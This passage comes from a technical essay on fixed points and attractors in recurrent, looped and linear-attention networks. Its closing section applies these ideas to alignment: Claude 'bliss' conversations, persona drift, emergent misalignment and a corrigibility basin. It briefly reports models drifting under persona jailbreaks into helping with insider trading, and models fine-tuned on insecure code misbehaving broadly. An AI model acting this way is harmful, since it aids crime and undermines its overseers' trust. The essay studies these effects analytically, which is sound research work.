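
In the version with attention, one step could stretch a small push away from a settled state about 27-fold in the worst direction, but after 16 steps such pushes had typically shrunk to about a tenth of their original size. This resembles the temporary growth that non-normal matrices allow, although Krishna and colleagues did not test that explanation. In the version without attention, the push was still almost twice its original size after 16 steps.

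*Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found both right and wrong answers among states that had nearly stopped, cycled, or moved regularly or irregularly. For example, one model solved a puzzle while cycling through three states. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) calls it an open question whether such motion does any computing or is just a slow part of coming to rest.

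Shi and colleagues also examined 4,320 Sudokus that one TRM still failed after a large budget of extra steps. The model's state had nearly settled on a wrong answer in only 239 of them, and was still moving irregularly in 4,073. Settling on a wrong answer is a rare kind of failure on Sudoku but a very persistent one. They gave each of the 239 states random pushes of seven sizes, the largest about as long as the state vector itself. After 64 more steps, every run still gave the same wrong answer. Most of the runs with large pushes had not returned to the original state, so many different states must decode to the same wrong answer.

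Changing the input worked better than pushing the state. Their method adds a guessed digit to the puzzle as if it were a clue, which changes the update map, and starts again. In one case, a wrong state that had been changing by less than one part in a million per step began to change by 22%, and the model went on to solve the puzzle. Their computer-assisted proofs for models trained on 4 × 4 Sudokus show how this can happen. As the input changes gradually, the wrong attractor merges with an unstable fixed point and both disappear, as in Sussillo and Barak's example of a ghost. Here the fixed points explain why the model gets stuck and why a new clue can free it.

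### Training the fixed points to be correct

In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) tried to train a model whose stable fixed points are correct solutions. They started from a TRM-style network, gave it a random starting state for each training run, and added a little noise at every step. The model learns to reach the solution from many starting states, and the noise helps it avoid settling too early on a wrong answer.

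With the usual 16 steps, these changes raised accuracy from 84.8% to 86.4% on hard Sudokus and from 44.9% to 82.2% on mazes. With 64 steps, the new model reached 93.0% and 88.9%. It reached 99.8% and 93.0% when it also ran from 128 random starting states and kept the answer from the run whose state was changing least. That selection rule works only if settled runs tend to be right. For the original TRM, it could do worse than a majority vote because some runs settled on wrong answers. Huang and colleagues therefore describe convergence as a learned proxy for correctness, not a guarantee of it.

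The gain on mazes may be partly due to a weak baseline. Shi and colleagues trained three ordinary TRMs on the same mazes and reported accuracies of 99.8% to 100%, although they restored the walls and end points before scoring. They also compared several methods on other puzzles, and the table shows accuracy when the model chose its own answer without a checker. Tapa and Heyawake are puzzles about shading squares in a grid. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad designed the Attractor Model.

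| Method | Sudoku | Harder mazes | Tapa | Heyawake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TRM | 86.0% | 91.6% | 72.8% | 86.4% |
| TRM with 6,400 steps | 98.1% | 85.1% | 67.7% | 84.3% |
| Equilibrium Reasoner | 98.8% | 87.4% | 17.4% | 18.8% |
| Attractor Model | 94.8% | 53.6% | 78.1% | 92.2% |
| Adding guessed clues | 99.7% | 99.1% | 86.7% | 94.5% |

The Equilibrium Reasoner did very well on Sudoku but badly on two shading puzzles, Tapa and Heyawake. Even with a checker to pick out any correct answer from its runs, it solved only 27% of the Tapa puzzles and 32% of the Heyawake puzzles, so for most of them no run ended at a correct answer. The method that makes resting states correct on Sudoku evidently does not work on every other kind of puzzle.

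### Running the loop for too long

Extra passes can also lose a correct answer. On the harder mazes, the ordinary TRM did worse with 6,400 steps than with its usual number. Accuracy returned to 91.6% when a checker could choose from all the answers produced during the longer run. The extra steps had therefore found almost no new solutions, and the model had sometimes output a later wrong answer instead of an earlier right one.

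*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports a stranger failure in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a forerunner of TRM. On hard Sudokus like those in its training data, the model kept the solution once it had found it. On very easy ones, with only a row or a single cell left to fill, it often reached the solution and then changed it. Its answers stayed stable on only about 75% of these easy puzzles.

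In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the damage from extra passes depended on how the model had been trained. On inputs of length 32, models trained with few passes to compose permutations of four items got 38% of positions right after 4 passes, 97% after 16 and 78% after 48. Models that added numbers modulo 60 fell from 75% after 8 passes to 5% after 48. By contrast, models that composed all 120 permutations of five items, trained with one pass per position, kept improving until they reached 99% after 32 passes. Huang and colleagues' model kept improving for far longer. On a smaller set of Sudokus, its accuracy rose from 84.3% after 16 steps to 96.1% after 1,024.

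For models that work through their input in order, Zhang and colleagues suggest stopping when the solved prefix should have reached the end of the input. A model that solves 2.4 positions per pass should need 20 passes for 48 positions. In a test at that length, this rule came close to the best accuracy possible with any number of passes, without requiring the state to settle.

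## Linear attention and state-space models

A looped transformer starts a new loop for every token. Attention without the softmax, called *linear attention*, can carry a fixed-size state from token to token, as a recurrent network does. This state is a matrix that stores information about past tokens, replacing the growing cache. Its update rule is simple enough that we can solve for the fixed points by hand.

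### Attention without the softmax

Dborin (2026), in *You Could Have Come Up With Kimi Delta Attention*, derives the update in a few lines. Without the softmax, the attention weights are just the scores of the current query q(t) against each key k(i), and the output is

o(t) = Σ_i v(i) (k(i)ᵀq(t)) = (Σ_i v(i)k(i)ᵀ) q(t)

The sum in brackets no longer involves the query, so the program can keep it as a single matrix S and update it at each token:

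S(t) = S(t−1) + v(t)k(t)ᵀ

The model reads the memory by multiplying S by a query. Suppose the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) come with the values 3 and 5. S is then the single row (3, 5), and the query (1, 0) retrieves 3. The size of S depends on the lengths of the key and value vectors, but not on the length of the text. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that one layer of a refined form of linear attention needs about 1 megabyte of memory, while one layer of ordinary multi-head attention needs 512 megabytes for a text of 32,000 tokens.

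Maheswaranathan and colleagues searched for fixed points with the input set to zero. In that case the matrix S never changes, so every matrix is a fixed point and every eigenvalue is 1, as in the rule "h becomes h + x". The update rule sets these eigenvalues to exactly 1, so they need no fine-tuning. But this perfect integrator is not a line attractor, because nothing pulls S back after a disturbance, and an error in S lasts as long as the memory does. If the input is constant but not zero, S grows by the same amount at every step and has no fixed point.

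The memory also becomes crowded, because keys of length d can point in at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If the key (1, 0) appears again with the value 4, S becomes (7, 5), so the query retrieves 7, the sum of the old value 3 and the new value 4.

### Forgetting and overwriting

One remedy is to multiply the old memory by a decay factor α between 0 and 1:

S(t) = αS(t−1) + v(t)k(t)ᵀ

If α is below 1 and the input stays constant, S converges from every starting state to

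S* = vkᵀ / (1 − α)

With α = 0.99, this is 100vkᵀ, and the time constant is about 100 tokens. With no input, S fades to zero.

State-space models, which grew out of the study of continuous dynamical systems, use much the same rule. The best-known example, Mamba, computes its decay factors from the current token and has a separate factor for each entry of the state. This lets a single layer solve the flip-flop language, which requires a factor of 0 at "write", to erase the old bit, and 1 at "ignore", to keep it.

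The *delta rule* overwrites instead of fading. It reads what the memory holds for the new key and adds only the difference from the new value:

S(t) = S(t−1) + β(v − S(t−1)k)kᵀ = S(t−1)(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ

Here k has length 1 and β is between 0 and 1. In the example, writing 4 at the key (1, 0) turns (3, 5) into (4, 5) if β is 1 and (3.5, 5) if β is 0.5.

The matrix I − βkkᵀ has an eigenvalue of 1 − β along k and 1 in every perpendicular direction. If the same key and value repeat, the error in the retrieved value is multiplied by 1 − β at each step, while values stored at perpendicular keys do not change. The fixed points are all the state matrices S for which Sk = v. They form an exact continuous attractor, which trained recurrent networks only approximate, but this attractor lasts only until a different key arrives.

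Gated DeltaNet, which several large models now use, combines the delta rule with decay. Its eigenvalues are α(1 − β) along k and α elsewhere, so for α below 1 there is again a single fixed point:

S* = βvkᵀ / (1 − α(1 − β))

With α = 0.99 and β = 0.5, the key retrieves 0.99v, and everything stored at perpendicular keys fades away. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), from Moonshot AI, gives each entry of the key its own decay factor. As *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains, KDA can therefore keep some parts of the memory while quickly forgetting others, although a single β still controls the overwriting.

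### Where the nonlinearity is

Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, write all these designs in one form:

h(t) = A(x(t)) h(t−1) + B(x(t))

A and B can depend nonlinearly on the token x, and other nonlinear functions process the output before it reaches the next layer. But for a given token, the layer's next state is a matrix times the old state plus a constant. Sun and Lu used this form to approximate GRUs, but it is exact for these layers.

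For a given input to the layer, the Jacobian is A at every state, so the linear description also holds far from the fixed point. Solving a linear equation gives the fixed point, so there is no need to minimize q or choose a threshold for slow points.

The difficulty is that each token has its own A, so the effect of several tokens on the state is a product of different matrices, as it is across a transformer's layers. In Mamba the matrices are diagonal, so we can multiply their diagonal entries directly. For example, 90 tokens with a factor of 0.99 and ten with a factor of 0.5 leave about 0.04% of a memory. Delta-rule matrices for different keys usually have different eigenvectors, so we cannot simply multiply their eigenvalues. However, none of these matrices can make a vector longer, so the temporary growth of non-normal systems cannot occur within a layer.

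Stacking layers makes the whole model nonlinear, because a layer's gates depend on the states of the layers below it. For example, an earlier "not" could change the update made for "good" one layer up. But stacking does not produce separate attractors like those of the flip-flop network. Suppose a stack has two fixed points under the same repeated token. At the lowest layer where they differ, A and B are the same for both, because the layers below are in the same state. Subtracting one fixed-point equation from the other shows that A leaves the difference between this layer's two states unchanged, so A must have an eigenvalue of exactly 1. If all the eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in magnitude, a repeated token can have only one fixed point.

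### Parity needs a negative eigenvalue

Eigenvalues also limit what these models can compute. The simplest case is *parity*, reporting whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Grazzi and colleagues give a solution that uses one number, h, which starts at 0. A one changes h to 1 − h, and a zero leaves h unchanged. The sequence 1, 1, 0, 1 then gives 1, 0, 0, 1.

The rule 1 − h has an eigenvalue of −1, but the original versions of Mamba and DeltaNet allow only eigenvalues between 0 and 1. During a long run of ones, their states either approach a limit from one side or keep growing. Under the rule 0.9h + 1, for example, the state rises through 1, 1.9 and 2.71 towards 10. Eventually the steps are too small for the computer's number format to represent, so odd and even counts give the same state. With an eigenvalue of 1, the state could count the ones, but the count would need more and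 more bits, and the readout would have to compute whether a large number is odd.

Sarrof and colleagues proved this limit for diagonal matrices in 2024, and Grazzi and colleagues extended it to matrices of any kind. A model with finite precision can solve parity at every length only if at least one layer has, for some input, a matrix with a negative or complex eigenvalue. To meet this condition, Grazzi and colleagues replace Mamba's decay factor s with 2s − 1, and β in the delta rule with 2β. The eigenvalues can then range from −1 to 1 without extra computation, and the matrices still never lengthen a vector.

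The eigenvalue must also depend on the input. If it were −1 at every token, the state would also flip on zeros and record only whether the number of tokens was odd. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) argues that a single layer must have both properties.

Counting modulo 3 requires a complex eigenvalue, because the state has to rotate through three positions. A single delta-rule matrix has only real eigenvalues, but with the extended range it can be a reflection, and two reflections make a rotation. A reflection can also swap two items. If k = (1, −1)/√2, then I − 2kkᵀ has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it exchanges the two entries of a vector. One layer can therefore solve the five-ball problem if each token makes a single swap.

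This got around a result in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, which showed that state-space models with diagonal or input-independent matrices are, like transformers, confined to TC⁰. Their recurrent form therefore does not help them with the five-ball problem. The order of swaps matters in that problem, but diagonal matrices give the same product in any order.

Grazzi and colleagues trained models on sequences of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on 40 to 256. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

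| Model | Eigenvalues | Parity | Modular arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | – | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| sLSTM, a nonlinear network | – | 1.00 | 0.79 |

On the five-item problem with single swaps, a one-layer DeltaNet with the extended range learned the task fully, while a five-layer DeltaNet with the original range generalized only slightly beyond its training length of 32. When one token could represent any permutation, which can require four swaps, every model's accuracy fell to zero before length 30. Spreading each permutation over four tokens helped, and the five-layer model with the extended range then worked well up to about 50 permutations.

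The change had little effect on ordinary language modeling. DeltaNets with up to 1.3 billion parameters trained stably with it. Their perplexity was slightly higher during training than that of DeltaNets without the change, but lower on mathematics and code.

### Fixed-Point RNNs

A reflection mixes the entries of the state in only one direction at a time. Movahedi, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed-Point RNNs*, obtain a dense matrix, which can mix all the entries at once, by repeating a cheap diagonal recurrence until its output settles. In a version with one number, each pass computes

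h(t) = 0.4h(t−1) + 0.5x(t) + 0.5h_old(t)

where h_old comes from the previous pass. If h(t−1) and x(t) are both 1, the passes give 0.9, 1.35, 1.575 and so on, towards 1.8. At the fixed point, h_old equals h, and solving for it gives h(t) = 0.8h(t−1) + x(t), a recurrence with a different decay factor. With vectors, a mixing matrix Q takes the place of the 0.5, and the fixed point follows a recurrence with a dense matrix. Because each pass is diagonal, the program can compute it for many tokens in parallel.

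This fixed point, like that of a deep equilibrium model, is a limit over repeated passes, so the state can still change from token to token.

Movahedi and colleagues trained a one-layer version of Mamba with this loop to track permutations of five items over 16 steps. The model kept working on longer sequences, while two-layer versions of Mamba and Mamba-2 could not learn the task even at length 16. An LSTM also solved the task. The loop could copy text only after they let its matrices depend on the output of the previous pass, which raised accuracy on sequences twice the training length from 11% to 94%. In the published version, they report the best results to date on the permutation tests and copying results that match other models'.

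The loop reduces the parallelism that makes diagonal models fast. On the permutation task, performance fell when training allowed fewer than 16 passes, which was the length of the training sequences. If the number of passes had to grow in proportion to text length, total computation would grow with the square of that length. During training on ordinary text of 2,048 tokens, the model needed far fewer passes than tokens. But it stopped iterating once the largest change in a pass fell below 10% of the largest entry, so its fixed points are approximate.

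### Memories that cannot correct themselves

The right eigenvalues make a task possible, but they do not make the memory robust. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, prove that a linear recurrent layer cannot keep several memories exactly and also correct errors between them. Consider a sequence that cancels out, such as the same swap made twice. A perfect tracker must return every memory c to itself. If the layer multiplies its state by A and adds a constant b over this sequence, then for any two memories

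A(c − c′) = (Ac + b) − (Ac′ + b) = c − c′

An error that moves the state from one memory towards another therefore persists unchanged. By contrast, each memory in Sussillo and Barak's nonlinear flip-flop is an attractor, so small errors disappear between pulses.

The trained layer is never perfect, so its errors accumulate. If two memories are a distance of 1 apart and the state drifts from the correct one toward the other by 0.001 per step, it is halfway there after 500 steps.

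Chung and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 60 tokens and recorded the longest test, up to 1,000 tokens, at which accuracy was still at least 90%. These are the results with two layers, from the best of 81 training runs for each entry:

| Model | Parity | Sums modulo 6 | Permutations of three items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 60 | 60 | Did not learn |
| Mamba with negative eigenvalues | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
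| Gated DeltaNet | 1,000 | 100 | 200 |
| KDA | 1,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Ordinary tanh network | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Drift can be too slow to matter. A linear network with a dense matrix and gates also reached 1,000 tokens on the three-item task, though only 400 on sums modulo 6. Parity is the easiest case because the error only changes sign at each 1 in the input, and the state has to move a long way before the readout confuses two memories. If the memories are evenly spaced around a circle, the readout can tolerate an angular error of up to 90 degrees with two memories, but only 30 degrees with six.

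Chung and colleagues added a little noise to the state at step 20 to see what happens to errors. In the tanh network, the noise shrank by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps. It also shrank in Mamba, but only because Mamba's decay factors shrink everything, including the differences between memories. Shrinking noise is therefore not enough to show that a memory is an attractor.

They also divided the spread of states around each memory by the distance between the closest memories. On the three-item task, the step at which this ratio first reached one half predicted how long a model would keep working, with a correlation of 0.87 on logarithmic scales. Replacing tanh with several other nonlinear functions gave equally robust memories, but rescaling the whole state vector did not. The nonlinearity has to shrink some directions more than others, depending on the state.

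### Large models that mix both kinds of attention

A fixed-size memory is bad at copying long passages and recalling exact details, which softmax attention does well. Many recent models therefore alternate linear recurrent layers with softmax attention layers. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) describes the attention layers as retrieving information and the recurrent layers as tracking state. The most common ratio is now three recurrent layers to one softmax layer.

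| Model | Linear layers | Linear to softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear (2025) | KDA | About 3 to 1 |
| Qwen3.5 (2026) | Gated DeltaNet | 3 to 1 |
| Olmo Hybrid (2026) | Gated DeltaNet | 3 to 1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (2026) | KDA | 34 to 11 |

The ratios for Kimi Linear and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 come from *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). The figure for GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu, comes from 李's *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？* (2026). The design also works at the largest scale. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (2026) describes Kimi K3 as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear, and 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* gives its size as 2.78 trillion parameters.

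*Kimi Linear* (Du, 2025) reports a cache up to 75% smaller, as we would expect if three-quarters of the layers have no growing cache. It is less clear that 3 linear layers to 1 softmax layer is the best ratio. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compared ratios from 24 to 1 down to 3 to 1. Among models with 340 million parameters, the version of Gated DeltaNet that did best on six standard tests had no softmax layers. But none of those tests measures long-range recall, which is the main reason for adding softmax layers.

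The cleanest comparison at a larger scale is between Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid. Three-quarters of Olmo 3's layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, and Merrill and colleagues replaced those layers with Gated DeltaNet to make the hybrid. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU with 49% fewer training tokens. On a recall test with 64,000 tokens, it scored 76.9 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. The hybrid's score was 85.0 with a different method of extending it to long texts. Merrill and colleagues prove that hybrids can solve problems related to running code that neither kind of layer can solve alone. But the hybrid scored lower than Olmo 3 on coding after the main stage of training (17.1 against 19.6) and only slightly higher after the next stage (32.9 against 32.1).

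Olmo Hybrid allows negative eigenvalues, but Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear do not, so the linear layers in those two models cannot solve parity at every length on their own.

A hybrid of linear and softmax attention layers brings back the growing cache, which complicates fixed-point analysis. A linear layer with decay settles exponentially if its input is constant. But if the layer sits above a softmax layer, its input may not be constant even when one token repeats forever. The input may approach a limit only as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of tokens so far, and the linear layer's state can then settle no faster.

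### Dynamics of trained models

Nobody appears to have published a map of the fixed points or slow modes of a trained language model of this kind. Such a map should be easier to make than the one for the sentiment classifiers, at least for a single layer, because the model computes its decay factors explicitly at every token. Researchers could record these factors and calculate how long each part of the memory lasts.

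The closest theoretical result is in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (2024), which proves that small differences between Mamba's states do not grow exponentially. This follows largely from decay factors that cannot exceed 1, so it holds before training as well as after. The paper also states that nearby states end up at the same fixed point or cycle whenever the largest Lyapunov exponent is zero or negative. This need not be true when the exponent is zero, since two nearby states in a perfect integrator, for example, stay the same distance apart.

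An experiment with small models suggests that training may not change Mamba's dynamics much. *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) compared Mamba with ordinary recurrent networks on a simple task. Mamba learned 2.7 times faster, but in most cases its hidden states still evolved much as they did in an untrained model. Training seemed to change mainly the readout, as in a *reservoir network*, where the recurrent weights stay random and only the output weights are trained. The fixed points of such a model would mostly reflect its initial weights.

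## What "attractor" and "basin" mean in arguments about AI alignment

AI safety researchers also say that language models have attractors and basins, usually without writing down an update map. These claims matter in practice because small errors should correct themselves if a model's good behavior is an attractor, and small fixes won't last if its bad behavior is one.

### What a technical claim must supply

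A complete claim that a system has an attractor supplies five things:

1. a state space
2. an update map
3. a set of states that the system stays in once it arrives
4. a neighbourhood of that set from which the system returns to it
5. a perturbation test, in which someone disturbs the settled system and checks that it comes back.

We need the perturbation test because runs can end up in the same region without any attraction. Under the rule "h becomes h + 1", every run that starts between 0 and 5 is between 30 and 35 after 30 steps, but a run pushed by 7 stays 7 away from where it would have been. If the system is random, the test also requires undisturbed runs for comparison, because runs may diverge even without a push.

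Looped transformers that settle can meet all five requirements. The paraphrasing cycles come close, since they mostly persisted after small edits to the text. Alignment claims are harder to assess, partly because they concern four different spaces.

| Space | State | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | The numbers inside a model as it processes text | The next layer or token |
| Conversations | The transcript so far | The models, the sampling rule and the program that passes messages |
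| Weights | The model's parameters during training | A training step |
| Values | An agent's goals | Revisions by the agent or its overseers |

An attractor in one space may have no counterpart in another. For example, weights don't change during an ordinary conversation, so observing a conversation cannot show a basin in weight space. But training changes the weights, and therefore the update map of every later conversation.

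### The "spiritual bliss" state

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, describes conversations between two copies of the model that began with a minimal prompt such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations contained spiritual language, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. In 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this pattern "a remarkably strong and unexpected attractor state".

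The state space and update map are clear enough here, and there is some evidence of a wide neighbourhood. The same state appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even though those tests gave the model specific tasks, some of them harmful. The set is less clear, because the card gives examples but no rule for deciding whether a transcript belongs to it. The card also reports no perturbation test, such as inserting a coding question at turn 30 and checking whether the talk of cosmic unity returns.

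Whether the conversation stays in the bliss state depends on the program that runs it. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically before reaching the bliss state. An ended conversation is an absorbing state, so the bliss state appears only if the program keeps generating replies.

Anthropic later ran the same kind of experiment on several models and reported the results in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Each model had 200 conversations of 30 turns.

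| Model | End state | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

The bliss state was absent from the 4.5 generation onwards. Consciousness also became less common as the main topic, falling from 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations to fewer than 5% of those of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The 32% bliss figure for Opus 4.1 is not directly comparable with the 2025 results, because the newer card describes bliss more narrowly, as long runs of all-caps affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji.

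### Why bliss?

Scott Alexander (2025), in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, suggests that Claude has a bias towards spiritual topics that is too small to notice in an ordinary answer but builds up when two copies respond to each other. He compares this to asking an image generator to reproduce its own output hundreds of times, which turns small biases into caricature.

Ordinary conversation would then be a fixed point that is unstable in one direction. If each turn multiplied the bias by 1.1, it would grow 17-fold in 30 turns. That explains why the conversation leaves ordinary topics, but not where it ends up. Something nonlinear has to stop the growth, as in the sine-wave network.

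Two Anthropic researchers, Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish, discussed this explanation in an interview, *Claude Finds God* (2025). Bowman thought it was about right. One of the interviewers, Clara Collier, objected that a self-reinforcing process should keep getting more manic, whereas these conversations eventually calm down. Fish agreed that they pass through distinct phases, from philosophy to mania to near silence. A single growing bias does not explain this sequence.

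*‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* compares three kinds of explanation: some property, such as simplicity, self-reference or agreement, increases every turn until it reaches its maximum; the models prefer bliss; or they retreat into it when they reach the limits of their abilities. One reader favored the preference explanation because Claude described the transcripts as joyful. The reply was that calling a state joyful is different from steering towards it, and that Claude's choices between tasks showed no strong preference for such states. The early endings also count against this explanation, since models that wanted bliss would have had a reason to keep talking.

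### Debates between models

One model reaches bliss when it talks to a copy of itself. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, asked whether other models have characteristic end states and whether one model can pull another towards its own. They had models debate 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns, and converted each message into a vector of 384 numbers. They call the regions where the debates end "attractor-like basins", a term they use "in analogy to dynamical-systems attractors".

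To measure how separate these regions are, they first had each model debate itself. They then computed

S = d² / W_A

where W_A is the average squared distance of model A's final messages from their own mean, and d² is the average squared distance between A's final messages and those of the nearest other model, B. The eight models scored from 1.50 to 4.08, and Ko and Geiping treat scores above 1 as evidence of separate basins.

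But S cannot be below 1. If D is the distance between the two models' means, then d² = W_A + W_B + D², so

S = 1 + (W_B + D²) / W_A

Two models with identical distributions of final messages would score 2, and four of the eight scores are below 2. Better evidence is that the debates started in a shared region and moved apart over the turns.

When two different models debated, Ko and Geiping measured how far each one's final message had moved from its own usual endpoint towards its partner's, where 0 means no movement and 1 means the full distance. The averages ranged from 0.27 for Claude Haiku to 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano. The final messages also moved off the line between the two endpoints, by 0.73 to 0.89 of the distance between them.

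These numbers need a baseline, because three unrelated random vectors would give similar ones. In high dimensions, they form a nearly equilateral triangle, so each vector projects to a point about 0.5 of the way along the opposite side and lies about 0.87 of a side length from it. So a model whose endpoint varies a lot from run to run could seem easy to influence even if its partner had no effect on it.

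Two other results more convincingly suggest that models influence each other. The final messages of two debating models were on average 24% closer together than the models' usual endpoints, whereas unrelated vectors would show no such change. Some of this closeness may come from replying to the same text. Claude Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation itself, which was Haiku's most distinctive habit. But a new partner changes the update map for the whole debate, while a perturbation test would disturb the conversation once and leave the map unchanged.

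### Pushing a settled loop

Kaplanski (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*. Kaplanski fed GPT-4o-mini's output back to it for 30 steps and inserted a piece of text partway through, then grouped similar stretches of text into clusters and treated each cluster as a basin.

In the main version, the program added each output to a growing transcript. Two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. Inserting 400 tokens of text written to fit the conversation raised this rate to about 67%. An evaluator without undisturbed runs for comparison would have attributed the entire 67% to the inserted text.

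Whether the change lasted depended on how much of the transcript the program kept. When it kept only the last 12,000 characters, an insertion of 400 tokens left about 36% of runs outside their original cluster at the end. Only about 16% were still in the cluster they had first jumped to. When the program kept the full transcript, the share of runs that left and stayed out passed 50% with insertions of around 400 tokens and reached 75–80% with insertions of 1,500 tokens.

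The version with limited memory is the better test for a basin. The inserted text drops out of memory after 10 to 15 steps, so any remaining effect must come from text the model has written since. With the full transcript, the inserted text is still present and can act as a constant input. The loop may have stayed away from its original cluster because of that input, without having entered another basin.

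In a third version, each output replaced the previous text. Almost every insertion seemed to succeed, because the inserted text became the next state. When the model saw the inserted text but the program did not store it as the state, switching fell to between 12% and 32%. Kaplanski warns that the clusters are patterns in embeddings and "not mechanistic proofs that the LLM has classical attractors".

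### Persona drift

Chatbots usually speak as a helpful assistant, but in long conversations they sometimes take on a different persona. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this change in the activations of three open models in *The Assistant Axis*. They asked each model to play 275 roles, such as an editor or a ghost, and subtracted the average activation for the roles from the average activation when the model answered as itself. The difference is a direction called the Assistant Axis, and an activation's position along it shows how close the model is to its usual persona.

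In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to that persona when the user wanted help with code or writing, but drifted away when the user described emotional problems or asked about the nature of AI. Lu and colleagues conclude that training steers models towards a region of persona space but "only loosely tethers them to it".

A position on this axis is not a state in the technical sense, because one number does not determine what the model will do next. Lu and colleagues also infer that the position depends mostly on the user's latest message and not on where the model was before. The latest message predicted the position well, with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 would be perfect, but it predicted the change since the previous turn poorly, with an R² of 0.10. However, their regression did not include the earlier position, so it doesn't directly compare the two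 influences.

If they are right, the model resembles the earlier rule 0.5h + x, in which the fixed point moves whenever the input x changes. That would also change how we read the conversation that they say shows "the presence of an Assistant attractor". In it, a prompt first made Qwen 3 32B play an information broker who helps with insider trading. After several ordinary requests for explanations, the model's position returned to the usual range, and it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the runs. The ordinary requests themselves may have moved it back. A cleaner test would disturb one of two identical conversations, send both the same neutral messages, and check whether their positions converge.

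The axis is useful whether or not it has an attractor. Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on it and corrected any activation that fell below the minimum. This cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four capability tests. The method differs from an attractor because it does nothing while the position stays above the minimum.

### Basins in the loss landscape

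During training, the weights are the state, and the update map is explicit. In its simplest form, gradient descent follows

w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇L(w(t))

where the loss L measures the model's errors on the training data and η is the step size. A basin is a set of weights from which training leads to the same minimum. At a minimum, the Jacobian of this map is I − ηH, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L. An eigenvalue h of H becomes 1 − ηh, so the minimum attracts in that direction if h is between 0 and 2/η. Real training adds randomness, because each step uses a different sample of data, and most optimizers also store running averages that belong to the state.

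This kind of basin comes up in discussions of *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave in unrelated ways too. Training can favor general misbehavior over misbehavior confined to the task even when no boundary separates the two into basins, so emergent misalignment doesn't by itself show that general misbehavior has a wider basin.

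Suppose that one weight, w₁, produces bad behavior only on the training task, while another, w₂, produces it everywhere and affects the output three times as strongly. Let the loss be

L = ½(w₁ + 3w₂ − 1)²

Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent moves in the direction (1, 3) and stops at (0.1, 0.3). The general weight then supplies 0.9 of the required output and the narrow weight 0.1. The purely narrow solution (1, 0) lies on the same line of minima, so it also has zero loss and training would leave it unchanged. Training reaches the first solution because it requires a smaller change to the weights.

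If training also slightly penalizes large weights, the line becomes a slow manifold, and a model that starts at (1, 0) drifts towards (0.1, 0.3). We could therefore test a basin claim by continuing to train a narrowly misaligned model on the same data and seeing whether its misalignment stays narrow. We also can't infer much about a model's alignment from its being in a basin alone, because L measures only errors on the training data. New training data changes L and its basins.

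### The corrigibility basin

A *corrigible* agent lets people correct it, for example by changing its goals or switching it off. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that there is a broad basin of attraction around corrigibility, which would mean that developers only need to build an agent that is close to corrigible. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes his reasoning and asks whether human values have such a basin too. Agents generally prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so a distorted preference tends to persist. A corrigible agent would instead want its successors to have its overseer's preferences, including any it has not yet fully adopted.

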